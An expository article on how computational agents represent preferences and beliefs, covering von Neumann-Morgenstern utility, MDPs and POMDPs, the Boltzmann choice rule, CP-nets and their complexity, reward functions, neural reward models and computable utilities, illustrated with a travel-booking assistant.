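# Representing preferences in computational agents: incomplete information, beliefs about beliefs and bounded rationality

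## Preferences, beliefs and choice: the basic concepts

A computational agent is a program that takes in information and chooses actions. To choose well, it needs to represent which results are better than others (its preferences) and how likely each result is (its beliefs), and it needs a rule for choosing an action based on both. The standard account comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires should affect its choices. Frank Ramsey sketched the central ideas in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them an axiomatic form in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended them in 1954 to cases where the agent is not given any probabilities. Researchers in artificial intelligence later based much of their work on this theory.

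In a recurring example, a software assistant books a journey for a traveller called Ana, who can go by train or plane.

### Preferences and utility

A preference relation describes how an agent ranks pairs of options. We write A ⪯ B when the agent considers B at least as good as A. If A ⪯ B holds but B ⪯ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B to A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A holds for every pair of options A and B, and transitive if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C imply A ⪯ C.

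The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ana prefers the plane to the train, the coach to the plane, and the train to the coach. Starting with a train ticket, she will swap it for a plane ticket, swap that for a coach ticket, and then pay a small fee to get her train ticket back. She has what she began with, less the fee, and her preferences allow her to repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have a view on which is better, and some versions of the theory do not require completeness.

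When there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences over them are complete and transitive, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number, with u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ⪯ B. So far, only the order of the numbers matters. For example, Ana likes a punctual flight best, then the train, then a late flight. The utilities 10, 6 and 0 represent these preferences, and so do 10, 4 and 0.

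Order would be enough if Ana could pick her outcome. But she picks a flight and finds out afterwards whether it is late. Decision theorists call such an option a lottery: it yields each of several outcomes with some probability. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Suppose the train is worth 6 to Ana, and the plane is worth 10 if on time and 0 if late, each with probability 0.5. The plane's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the train is the better choice. If the train were worth 4, the plane would be better, although the order of the three outcomes would be the same. The choice therefore depends on the distances between the utilities, so these must be determined as well as the order.

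Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how much a person values an outcome. We can assign 0 to the late flight and 10 to the punctual flight, and ask Ana what chance of punctuality would leave her indifferent between flying and taking the train. If she answers 0.6, the train is worth 6. The real chance is only 0.5, so this method also shows that she should take the train.

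This procedure presumes that Ana judges lotteries by their average utility, and one might wonder why she should. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem that starts from preferences alone. Let {pA, (1−p)B} stand for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. They assumed four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
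3. Continuity: if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and {pA, (1−p)C}.
4. Independence: if A ⪯ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p.

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

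L ⪯ M if and only if EU(L) ≤ EU(M).

A person obeys the axioms if and only if they choose as if to maximize the expected value of a utility function u. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild asks when a computer could work out u.

The preferences determine u only up to its scale and zero point. If u fits them, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. If we double all of Ana's utilities and add 3, the train has utility 15, a punctual flight 23 and a late flight 3. The plane's expected utility is then 13, so Ana still prefers the train. Her original utility of 6 for the train therefore means only that the train lies six tenths of the way from a late flight to a punctual one. For the same reason, comparing Ana's 6 with another traveller's 6 requires a further assumption.

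Both new axioms have critics. Continuity implies that people should accept some tiny chance of death to gain ten dollars. Many people reject this, though the same people will cross a road, at a small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in a case that the economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which, out of a hundred tickets, 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing in both. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34·u(2,400) is greater than 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Theorists still disagree over whether people are irrational here or the axiom is too strong.

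The theorem also assumes that probabilities, such as Ana's 0.5, are given with the options. Savage dealt with this by replacing lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. He used a longer list of axioms to derive both a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's own beliefs. The formula for expected utility stays the same, but the agent's degrees of belief replace the given probabilities.

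### Choosing over several steps

Booking a journey usually takes more than one decision. The common model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states of the world; a set of actions; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s; and a reward function R(s, a), which expresses utility step by step, as a number for each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, regardless of how the agent got there.

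A policy π is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Its value in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest in every state. One can find it by working out the best action with one step to go, then with two steps to go, and so on until the values stop changing much.

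Suppose the assistant can also wait a day for the airline to announce whether the flight is on time, and suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Half the time the assistant will then book the flight, worth 10, and half the time the train, worth 6, for an average of 8. Discounted by one day, waiting is worth 7.2, which is more than the 6 from booking the train now.

In an MDP the agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in. The partially observable version, the POMDP, drops that assumption. After each action the agent receives an observation o, with a probability O(s′, a, o) that depends on the action and the state it led to. The agent keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states of the world, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

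b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate how an agent updates its beliefs with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. A move goes the right way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put. At the start, the agent believes it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, it assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.74.

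The belief state summarizes everything in the agent's history that is relevant to where it is, so a policy can take the belief state as input instead of the true state. An agent that acted only on the most likely state would be simpler, but it could never tell that it was lost and so would never see a reason to ask for directions. In a POMDP, asking a question is an action like any other. It takes time, and the agent benefits from what it learns.

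### The Boltzmann choice rule

An agent that maximizes expected utility books the train every time. People are less consistent, and researchers who model them often use the Boltzmann choice rule, under which better options are chosen more often but not always. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, β is a coefficient for how rational the chooser is. Written with expected utilities, the rule is

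P(option) = exp(β · EU(option)) / Σ exp(β · EU(other)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options, including the one in question. With β = 1, Ana takes the train with probability exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(5)), or about 73 percent. With β = 0 she tosses a coin, and with β = 5 she takes the train more than 99 percent of the time.

Adding a constant to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged, but changing the unit of utility affects them. Doubling Ana's utilities raises the train's share to 88 percent, even though her preferences stay the same by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. A value of β is therefore meaningful only if the unit of utility is also specified.

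The rule descends from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, and *LESS is More* inherits from that literature a complaint about duplicates. 

*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human behaviour for robotics, explains that adding a second copy of an option distorts the probabilities. If Ana is offered two identical trains and one plane, the rule predicts she will take a train 84 percent of the time instead of 73, though nothing she cares about has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes alternatives, such as models in which random noise disturbs the utilities and the chooser always picks the best option. The rule is still the standard, however. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train language models on people's comparisons of outputs usually assume it, with one fixed β for everybody. There are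 also arguments that an agent with limited computing power should choose this way.

### Partial observation, incomplete information and incomplete preferences

People often confuse partial observation with incomplete information. Under partial observation, the agent sees only some features of the state of the world. The assistant may know exactly what Ana wants but not whether her aircraft has left its previous airport. Under incomplete information, the agent does not know some part of the decision problem itself. The assistant may have perfect flight data but not know whether a late arrival would be a nuisance or a disaster for Ana.

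Preferences are incomplete when the ranking itself has gaps, regardless of how much anyone knows about it. Ana may find the plane neither better nor worse than a scenic night train, nor equally good. Better flight data would fix the assistant's partial observation, and asking Ana might fix its incomplete information, but neither would supply a ranking that Ana does not have.

Modellers can often treat incomplete information as partial observation. They include Ana's tastes in the state as a feature that the assistant cannot see, and give the assistant a probability distribution over them. Jeon and colleagues similarly use a robot that starts with a belief over possible reward functions and updates it whenever a person makes a choice. This approach does not work for incomplete preferences, at least if every candidate in the distribution is a complete ranking.

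### Utility as description and utility in storage

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that the function is represented inside the agent. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, held only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On this descriptive reading, u is an observer's summary of choices. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, similarly notes that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts to choose but not how the agent arrives at them, so the agent may do so by habit or by calculation.

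On the other reading, the program stores the numbers and consults them. Suppose one booking assistant holds only the instruction "book the train", while another stores the utilities (10 for a punctual flight, 6 for the train and 0 for a late flight) and the 0.5 probability that the flight is punctual, and calculates which to book. Both book the train, and the same utility function describes both. If the chance of a punctual flight rises to 0.9, the second assistant computes 9 for the plane against 6 for the train and switches to the plane, while the first keeps booking trains.

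*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because, although it keeps water in the bottle, it does not search for ways to do so. The only objective one can attribute to the cap from its behaviour is the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

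Language models are a harder case because nobody wrote a utility function into them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They swapped the order of the options, counted the answers, and fitted a utility with a mean and a variance to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, and the authors conclude that such models have coherent value systems and represent utilities internally.

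The low rate of cycles is good evidence for the descriptive reading. It is weaker evidence of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to rank the options. Against the stored reading, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a fitted utility function may summarize a model's choices without showing what inside the model produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that a derived utility function need not match an agent's actual desires, but suggests that such a match is often the best explanation of orderly choices. That seems reasonable for people, but for a neural network one would also want evidence from inside the network.

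### Three obstacles

The designer of an agent with a stored utility function must decide what that function contains. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economists take an agent's preferences and beliefs as given, following the maxim that there is no arguing about taste, whereas designers of AI systems must specify the objective and, to some extent, the process that forms beliefs. For example, the designer must choose whether the assistant's utility of 6 for the train comes from Ana's own answers, her past trips or the average customer, and where its estimate of delays comes from. Even a careful designer then faces three difficulties.

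The assistant lacks information about both the world and Ana. It cannot tell whether the plane will be late, and it may not know whether the train is worth 6 to her or 4. Since the plane is worth 5 to her on average, the assistant should buy the train ticket if the train is worth 6 and the plane ticket if the train is worth 4.

Other agents have beliefs about the assistant's beliefs. Suppose the airline sets its fares with a program that estimates from each search how keen the customer is. A well-designed assistant would then search in a way that hides Ana's interest, and the pricing program, if also well designed, would allow for that. The assistant's best action now depends on what the pricing program believes about the assistant's beliefs, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding levels of belief.

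The assistant also cannot compute everything the theory requires. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten steps, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories. Under the Markov assumption, the assistant needs only 10,000 transition probabilities for each action, provided these stay the same from step to step. Even so, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that exact belief updating and exact maximization are usually infeasible in practice. The assistant also has limited time to compute, since it must book Ana's ticket before the fare changes.

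## How preferences over many attributes are stored

So far Ana's utilities have formed a list, with one number for each of three outcomes. An actual journey has many attributes, such as the means of transport, the time of day, the seat and whether the fare is refundable. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of outcomes, so twenty of them give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. A computer can easily store a million numbers, but somebody has to supply them, and at ten seconds each this would take Ana four months without a break. Every compact format therefore relies on an assumption about how the attributes combine, and each assumption rules out some preferences.

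### Additive and generalized additive utility

An additive utility function gives each attribute its own term:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₂₀(x₂₀)

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the values of the 20 attributes in outcome x. Each term needs two numbers, which makes 40, or 20 if we set each term to zero at the worse value of its attribute.

The formula cannot represent attributes that interact. Suppose Ana prefers to travel in the morning if she goes by train, because she can work on board, and in the evening if she flies, because the airport is quieter. The first preference requires the term for morning to be larger than the term for evening, and the second requires it to be smaller. The same problem arises with gambles. Suppose one gamble is a coin toss between a morning train and an evening flight, and another is a coin toss between an evening train and a morning flight. Train, plane, morning and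 evening each have probability one half in both gambles, so an additive function gives both the same expected utility, even though Ana is sure to get the hour she prefers only in the first.

Generalized additive functions allow terms over small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012), in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, write them as

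v(x) = v₁(P₁) + v₂(P₂) + … + vₖ(Pₖ)

where each P stands for the values that x gives to one group. With transport and time of day in the same group, Ana's preference fits. If the 20 attributes form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, 19 overlapping pairs are enough. Each pair needs four numbers, for a total of 76. Eighteen overlapping triples need 144. A group of ten attributes needs 1,024 by itself, and a single group of all 20 brings back the full table, so the format saves space only while the groups stay small.

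Brafman and colleagues require only that v put the outcomes in the right order. Representing preferences over gambles requires a stronger condition, generalized additive independence. Ana must be indifferent between two gambles if, for every group, each combination of the group's values is as likely under one gamble as under the other.

### CP-nets

Even 76 numbers are hard to get from a traveller who has never thought of her seat in units of utility. Comparisons are easier. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, start from statements such as "with fish soup I prefer white wine", on the understanding that everything else stays equal. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, stores such statements in a graph with tables. The assistant would build Ana's in three steps:

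1. Make each attribute a node of the graph.
2. For each attribute, find out which other attributes affect how Ana ranks its values. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute.
3. For each combination of the parents' values, enter in the attribute's table how Ana ranks its own values.

An attribute with k yes-or-no parents has a table of 2ᵏ rows. A chain of 20 attributes needs 39 rows, one for the first attribute and two for each of the others. Each row holds one comparison instead of a number.

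Take Ana's preferences about transport and time of day, writing ≻ for "better than":

- Transport: train ≻ plane.
- Time, if by train: morning ≻ evening.
- Time, if by plane: evening ≻ morning.

Each row ranks journeys that differ in one attribute only. The rows for time put a morning train above an evening train, and an evening flight above a morning flight. The row for transport puts an evening train above an evening flight. Together they give a complete order:

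morning train ≻ evening train ≻ evening flight ≻ morning flight

Ana prefers a train at the wrong hour to a flight at the right hour, although nobody asked her to weigh the hour against the means of transport. This follows from "all else equal", because her preference for trains has to hold in the evening as well as in the morning. In general, a bad value for a parent is worse than a bad value for one of its children.

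The designer should check that Ana means this. Perhaps she only wants the hour to suit the transport and does not otherwise care how she travels. Entering this as indifference between train and plane produces a contradiction. A morning train would be better than an evening train, which would be as good as an evening flight. The evening flight would be better than a morning flight, which would be as good as the morning train, so the morning train would be better than itself. A net with arrows in both directions works. In it, she prefers the train in the morning and the plane in the evening, and her preferred hour depends on the transport as before. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, give a similar case of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and note that no net without cycles yields the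 same preferences. However, a cyclic net may contradict itself, while an acyclic net always has at least one ranking that fits it.

Transport and seat have no arrow between them. Ana prefers the train to the plane and a window seat to an aisle seat, so a window seat on the train is best and an aisle seat on the plane is worst. But an aisle seat on the train and a window seat on the plane differ in both attributes, so neither row applies and the net leaves them unranked. The net looks the same whether Ana has a preference between them that the assistant hasn't heard yet or has none.

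A CP-net represents all the rankings that agree with its tables. One outcome dominates another if it is better in every one of those rankings. An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in an acyclic net, one outcome dominates another exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the worse outcome to the better one.

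### Finding the best outcome and comparing two outcomes

The assistant can find the best outcome of an acyclic net in one pass through the attributes. It handles parents before children and sets each attribute to its best value given the values already chosen. For Ana, it picks the train and then the morning. If the trains are full, it sets the transport to "plane" and then picks the evening flight. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

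The pass assumes that the assistant can combine values freely, but railways and airlines sell a limited list of tickets, and the best combination may not be on it. The assistant must then compare the available tickets, and testing whether one dominates another requires searching for a chain of flips.

An early wrong step can make the search fail. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone dressing for the evening prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. He wants a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they do not. A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt beats a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because he can get from the worse outfit to the better one by changing the jacket and then the shirt. If he changes the trousers first, he cannot reach the better outfit, because no improving flip turns black trousers white again.

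The worst-case difficulty of the test depends on the shape of the graph. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows as a polynomial in its size. For problems in the class NP, every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

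Boutilier and colleagues worked out the cases with few paths between attributes. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) showed that the test is NP-hard even when no attribute has more than three parents. The earlier proof needed to allow up to six. Goldsmith and colleagues settled the general case, which allows cycles. The table gives the results for yes-or-no attributes.

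| Shape of the net | Does one outcome dominate another? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent each) | Quadratic time | Boutilier and colleagues |
| No loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions, and a fixed limit on parents | Polynomial time | Boutilier and colleagues |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete | Boutilier and colleagues |
| At most polynomially many such paths | NP-complete | Boutilier and colleagues |
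| Any acyclic net | NP-hard; membership in NP open | Lukasiewicz and Malizia |
| Any net, cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete, even if the net is consistent | Goldsmith and colleagues |

The quadratic figure for trees is the time needed to find the chain of flips, which can itself be quadratically long. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) reports that linear time is enough to decide whether a chain exists without finding it.

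Goldsmith and colleagues prove the PSPACE result by turning any planning problem of a standard type into a CP-net. An improving flip resembles a planning action that changes one fact about the world when certain preconditions hold. The construction produces cycles, so it does not show that acyclic nets are equally hard. Boutilier and colleagues cite a case in which the chain of flips is exponentially long for acyclic nets with no limit on the number of parents. That chain is the obvious proof of a yes answer, and its length helps to explain why nobody has shown that the problem is in NP.

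The fast method for trees can miss a chain of flips when an attribute has more than two values. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) describes a class of nets that avoids this problem. In its example of an online auction, the price can take 1,000 values, but a buyer always prefers a lower price and a seller a higher one. The preferred means of payment depends only on whether the price is above $50. The search therefore needs only two prices, one on each side of the threshold, and the test is no harder than for a yes-or-no attribute.

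The assistant often doesn't need dominance tests. To show Ana a list of tickets, it only has to avoid placing a ticket above one that dominates it. For any acyclic net, Boutilier and colleagues' method sorts m tickets with n attributes in time proportional to n·m². With 50 tickets and 20 attributes, that is on the order of 50,000 steps. However, the order of two tickets on the list does not prove that Ana prefers the higher one. If the assistant does need proof, some dominance tests are fast even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes an algorithm for acyclic nets that splits a dominance test into tests on smaller nets and sometimes answers no after a single check.

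### Adding importance and numbers

TCP-nets, or CP-nets with tradeoffs, can rank the pair that Ana's second net left open. *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2013) adds statements that one attribute matters more than another. If Ana says that transport matters more than the seat, an aisle seat on the train ranks above a window seat on the plane. Importance can depend on other attributes. Brafman and colleagues describe a traveller who, on a daytime flight with KLM, cares more about a stop in Amsterdam than about flying business class, because he likes the airport's casino. On a daytime flight with British Airways, he cares more about business class.

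Importance in this sense allows no trade-offs, so if journey length matters more than the seat, no seat can make up for a single extra minute. But Ana may well think that a window seat is worth an extra twenty minutes but not an extra hour, and the assistant needs numbers to store that preference.

A UCP-net keeps the graph of a CP-net and puts numbers in the tables. Each attribute has a term that depends on its own value and its parents' values, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of these terms. The utility function is therefore generalized additive, with each group made up of an attribute and its parents. The numbers must also respect the preferences in the graph. Brafman and colleagues explain that changing an attribute to a value its table ranks higher must raise the total, even after counting the effect on its children's terms.

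Suppose that in Ana's first net the train contributes 3 and the plane 0, while the right hour for the chosen transport contributes 2 and the wrong hour 0. The morning train then scores 5, the evening train 3, the evening flight 2 and the morning flight 0, which matches the order above. If the train contributed only 1, the evening train would score 1 and the evening flight 2, and the condition would fail.

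The assistant can now compare two journeys by adding up a score for each, but dominance testing is still hard because a higher score does not prove dominance. In Ana's second net, scoring the train 3 and the window 1 puts an aisle seat on the train ahead of a window seat on other transport. Scoring the train 1 and the window 3 reverses that order, and both sets of numbers fit the net. The scores can show that one outcome does not dominate another, because an outcome that scores no higher cannot be better in every ranking that fits the net.

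Brafman and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net has a function of this form that agrees with it. A program can find one by writing the conditions as linear inequalities and solving them, which takes polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on the size of each attribute's neighbourhood (its parents, its children and its children's other parents). But the solver may return any numbers that satisfy the inequalities, so the differences between them are arbitrary. The numbers are good enough for picking a ticket when every outcome is certain. An assistant that used them to weigh a 50 percent chance of a late flight would be acting on the solver's choice of numbers instead of Ana's preferences.

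### What a reward function cannot hold

A reward function R(s, a) also stores preferences compactly, in this case over whole histories. With 100 states and five actions, it takes 500 numbers, however many histories are possible. The saving again comes from additivity, here over time steps instead of attributes, because a history's value is the discounted sum of its rewards.

Interactions between steps therefore cause the same trouble as interactions between attributes. Suppose Ana chooses between train and plane for the outward leg and again for the return, and the state records only which leg she is on. She wants to come back the way she went, because she leaves her car at the station or the airport. She prefers train-train to train-plane only if the train has a higher reward than the plane on the return leg, and plane-plane to plane-train only if it has a lower one. No reward function satisfies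 both conditions, whatever the discount factor. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that no reward on single states and actions can capture certain tasks of several kinds.

One can repair this case by adding the outward choice to the state, which amounts to a term over a pair of attributes. Other preferences require the state to record more. If Ana misses a meeting once her delays total more than an hour, she can absorb one 40-minute delay but not two, so the state has to include the running total. If the state includes the whole history, a reward function can express any utility over histories of limited length, but its table is then as long as the list of histories. A reward function also gives every policy a value, so it ranks every pair of policies, even those on which Ana has no view.

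### Neural reward models

All of these formats require somebody to name the attributes or states first. A neural reward model avoids this step by taking a description of an outcome, such as the text of an itinerary or a chatbot's answer, and returning a single number. Developers usually train the network on pairs of outcomes where a person has picked one from each pair, adjusting it until the Boltzmann choice rule assigns high probability to the recorded picks.

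The network's size does not depend on the number of possible outcomes, and the network gives a value even to outcomes that nobody has compared. By contrast, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models are a plain list, with no entry for outcomes outside their set.

A trained network lacks the guarantee that comes with an explicit rule. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the single row "window over aisle" settles 2¹⁹ = 524,288 comparisons, one for each combination of the other attributes. A network trained on examples may get nearly all of these right and still rank the aisle above the window in some combination that the training pairs did not cover. Checking every combination is infeasible when the input is free text. A network is also harder to correct. If Ana changes her mind about seats, the assistant can edit one row of a table, but retraining a network may also change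 its values for other things.

The network also assigns numbers to the aisle seat on the train and the window seat on the plane, even if no training pair bears on that choice. Two close numbers may mean that Ana is nearly indifferent, that she has no ranking, or that there was too little data.

Under the Boltzmann rule, the distances between the numbers reflect how consistently people chose one outcome over the other, whereas with the linear inequalities they were arbitrary. But consistency depends on how carefully people answer as well as on how strongly they prefer one outcome. With the usual single β for everybody, a traveller who answers carelessly looks the same as one who hardly minds which ticket she gets.

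## Which preferences a computer can evaluate

If there are finitely many outcomes, a program can look up their utilities in a table, provided somebody can write the numbers down. But many models have infinitely many outcomes. For example, a delay can be any real number of minutes, and an agent that never shuts down has an infinite history. A program must then compute the utility from a description of the outcome, and for some preferences no such program exists.

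### Why computable functions are continuous

A program reads an infinite history one day at a time, or a real number one digit at a time. The utility it computes is also a real number, so in general the program can only approximate it. A utility function u is computable if some program, given any precision ε above zero and piece-by-piece access to an outcome x, always halts and prints a number within ε of u(x).

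A program that halts has read only a finite part of x. It prints the same number for every outcome that begins with that part, so the utilities of any two such outcomes differ by at most 2ε. A computable utility function is therefore continuous, meaning that outcomes have utilities as close as we like if they share a long enough beginning. Lopez-Wild calls this a fundamental theorem of computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that extends the theory of computation to real numbers and similar spaces.

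Discounted rewards pass this test. Suppose the assistant books a journey for Ana every month forever, each worth between 0 and 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The journeys after the first n add at most 100 · 0.9ⁿ to the total. This is less than 0.1 when n is 66, so a program can compute the total to within 0.1 by adding the first 66 discounted rewards.

A computer cannot evaluate a utility function that jumps at a sharp threshold. Suppose a delay of at most 60 minutes is worth 10 to Ana and any longer delay is worth 0. If the delay is exactly 60 minutes, the program reads 60.000 and further zeros, but however many digits it reads, a slightly longer delay could start with the same ones. It therefore can never safely print either 10 or 0. If the utility instead falls steadily from 10 at 60 minutes to 0 at 61, the problem disappears.

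Continuity is necessary but not sufficient for a utility function to be computable. There are more real numbers than programs, so some real numbers have digits that no program can generate. If the train's place on Ana's scale from a late flight to a punctual one were such a number, her utility function would be uncomputable even with only three outcomes.

### Computing a utility from preferences

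In general, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives no method for calculating the utility function. Lopez-Wild gives a condition on the preferences under which a program can calculate it.

The idea already works for Ana's three outcomes. The train's utility depends on the chance p of a punctual flight at which she is indifferent between flying and taking the train. The classical proof shows that there is exactly one such p, but not how to find it. Testing candidates one by one would not help, because the right p may be irrational and because a program can never confirm that two real numbers are equal by comparing them ever more precisely.

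Strict preferences are easier to confirm. Suppose one program can list the lotteries Ana considers strictly worse than the train, and another can list those she considers strictly better. The lists may be endless and in any order. Once p = 0.5 has appeared on the first list and p = 0.7 on the second, the train's utility must lie between 5 and 7 on the scale from 0 to 10. If the utility is 6, every p except 0.6 eventually appears on one of the lists. The assistant can therefore estimate the train's utility to any precision without confirming that Ana is indifferent between the train and a lottery.

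Lopez-Wild extends this to infinite sets of outcomes, as long as a countable list of simple outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome and a program can compute the distances between the simple ones. Among the real numbers, for example, the rational numbers can serve as the simple outcomes. (The technical name for such a set is a computable Polish space, and the definition also requires that it have no gaps.) A simple lottery has finitely many simple outcomes, each with a rational probability. Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation computable continuous if it meets two conditions:

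1. If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preference survives any sufficiently small change to either lottery.
2. For each simple lottery, a program can list all the lotteries that are strictly better and all those that are strictly worse. It does this by listing regions, each consisting of the lotteries within some rational distance of a simple one.

If the relation also satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a computable utility function whose expected value represents it. The proof assigns the value 0 to a simple lottery R and the value 1 to a better one, S. For a rational q between 0 and 1, the mixture that yields S with probability q and R otherwise has value q. A program can find the simple lotteries worth more than q and those worth less by listing the ones above and below that mixture.

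Values outside this range require a different mixture. To test whether a lottery P is worth more than 2, the program compares S with an even chance of P or R. That mixture has half the value of P, so it is preferred to S exactly when P is worth more than 2. The proof then covers the remaining lotteries using simple ones whose values approach q. The utility of an outcome is the value of the lottery that yields it for certain.

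The theorem does not bound how long the computation takes, which Lopez-Wild leaves to later work. A computable utility also does not settle every choice. If two tickets have exactly the same expected utility, a program that keeps computing until it finds a difference will never stop. The assistant can avoid this by stopping once it has established that the tickets' expected utilities differ by less than, say, 0.01, and booking either one.

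The first condition also rules out unbounded utilities. If utility had no upper limit, then for every n there would be an outcome worth at least n². A lottery could yield this outcome with probability 1/n and the train otherwise. As n grows, the lottery approaches the certainty of the train, but its expected utility, which is at least n, grows without limit. Small changes to a lottery would then reverse strict preferences. The theorem therefore does not cover a traveller whose utility equals her wealth in dollars if her wealth has no upper limit.

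Lopez-Wild also has a partial result in the other direction. If u is a computable utility function and the set of outcomes is computably compact, then ranking lotteries by the expected value of u gives a computable continuous relation. A set is compact if every infinite collection of open regions that covers it contains a finite collection that also covers it, and it is computably compact if a program can find such a finite collection. The set of delays from 0 to 180 minutes is computably compact, unlike the set of all real numbers.

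Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the result holds without compactness. The proof uses compactness only to obtain a computable bound on u, which lets a program approximate expected utilities. But every bounded function has a whole-number bound, which is computable, so the same argument seems to work for any bounded computable utility. If u is unbounded, some lotteries have no finite expected utility, and ranking by expected utility fails whether or not u is computable.

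### Choosing from an endless series of offers

In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) present a negative result that seems to conflict with Lopez-Wild's theorem. They study a decision maker who sees an endless sequence of alternatives, one at a time, drawn from a finite set. A decision rule assigns a decision to every possible sequence. It is a stopping rule if, for every sequence, there is a point after which later entries don't affect the decision. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee show that the rules a computer can follow are exactly the stopping rules.

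One of their examples has two alternatives, x* and y. The rule is to choose x* if it appears anywhere in the sequence and otherwise the first entry, which is then y. On an endless run of y's, a computer following this rule never reaches a decision, because x* could always be the next entry. For somebody who prefers x* to y, the rule amounts to choosing the best alternative in the sequence. The same reasoning covers any ranking of finitely many alternatives with a single best one. Maximizing over all possible infinite sequences is therefore uncomputable, even though the ranking fits in a short table.

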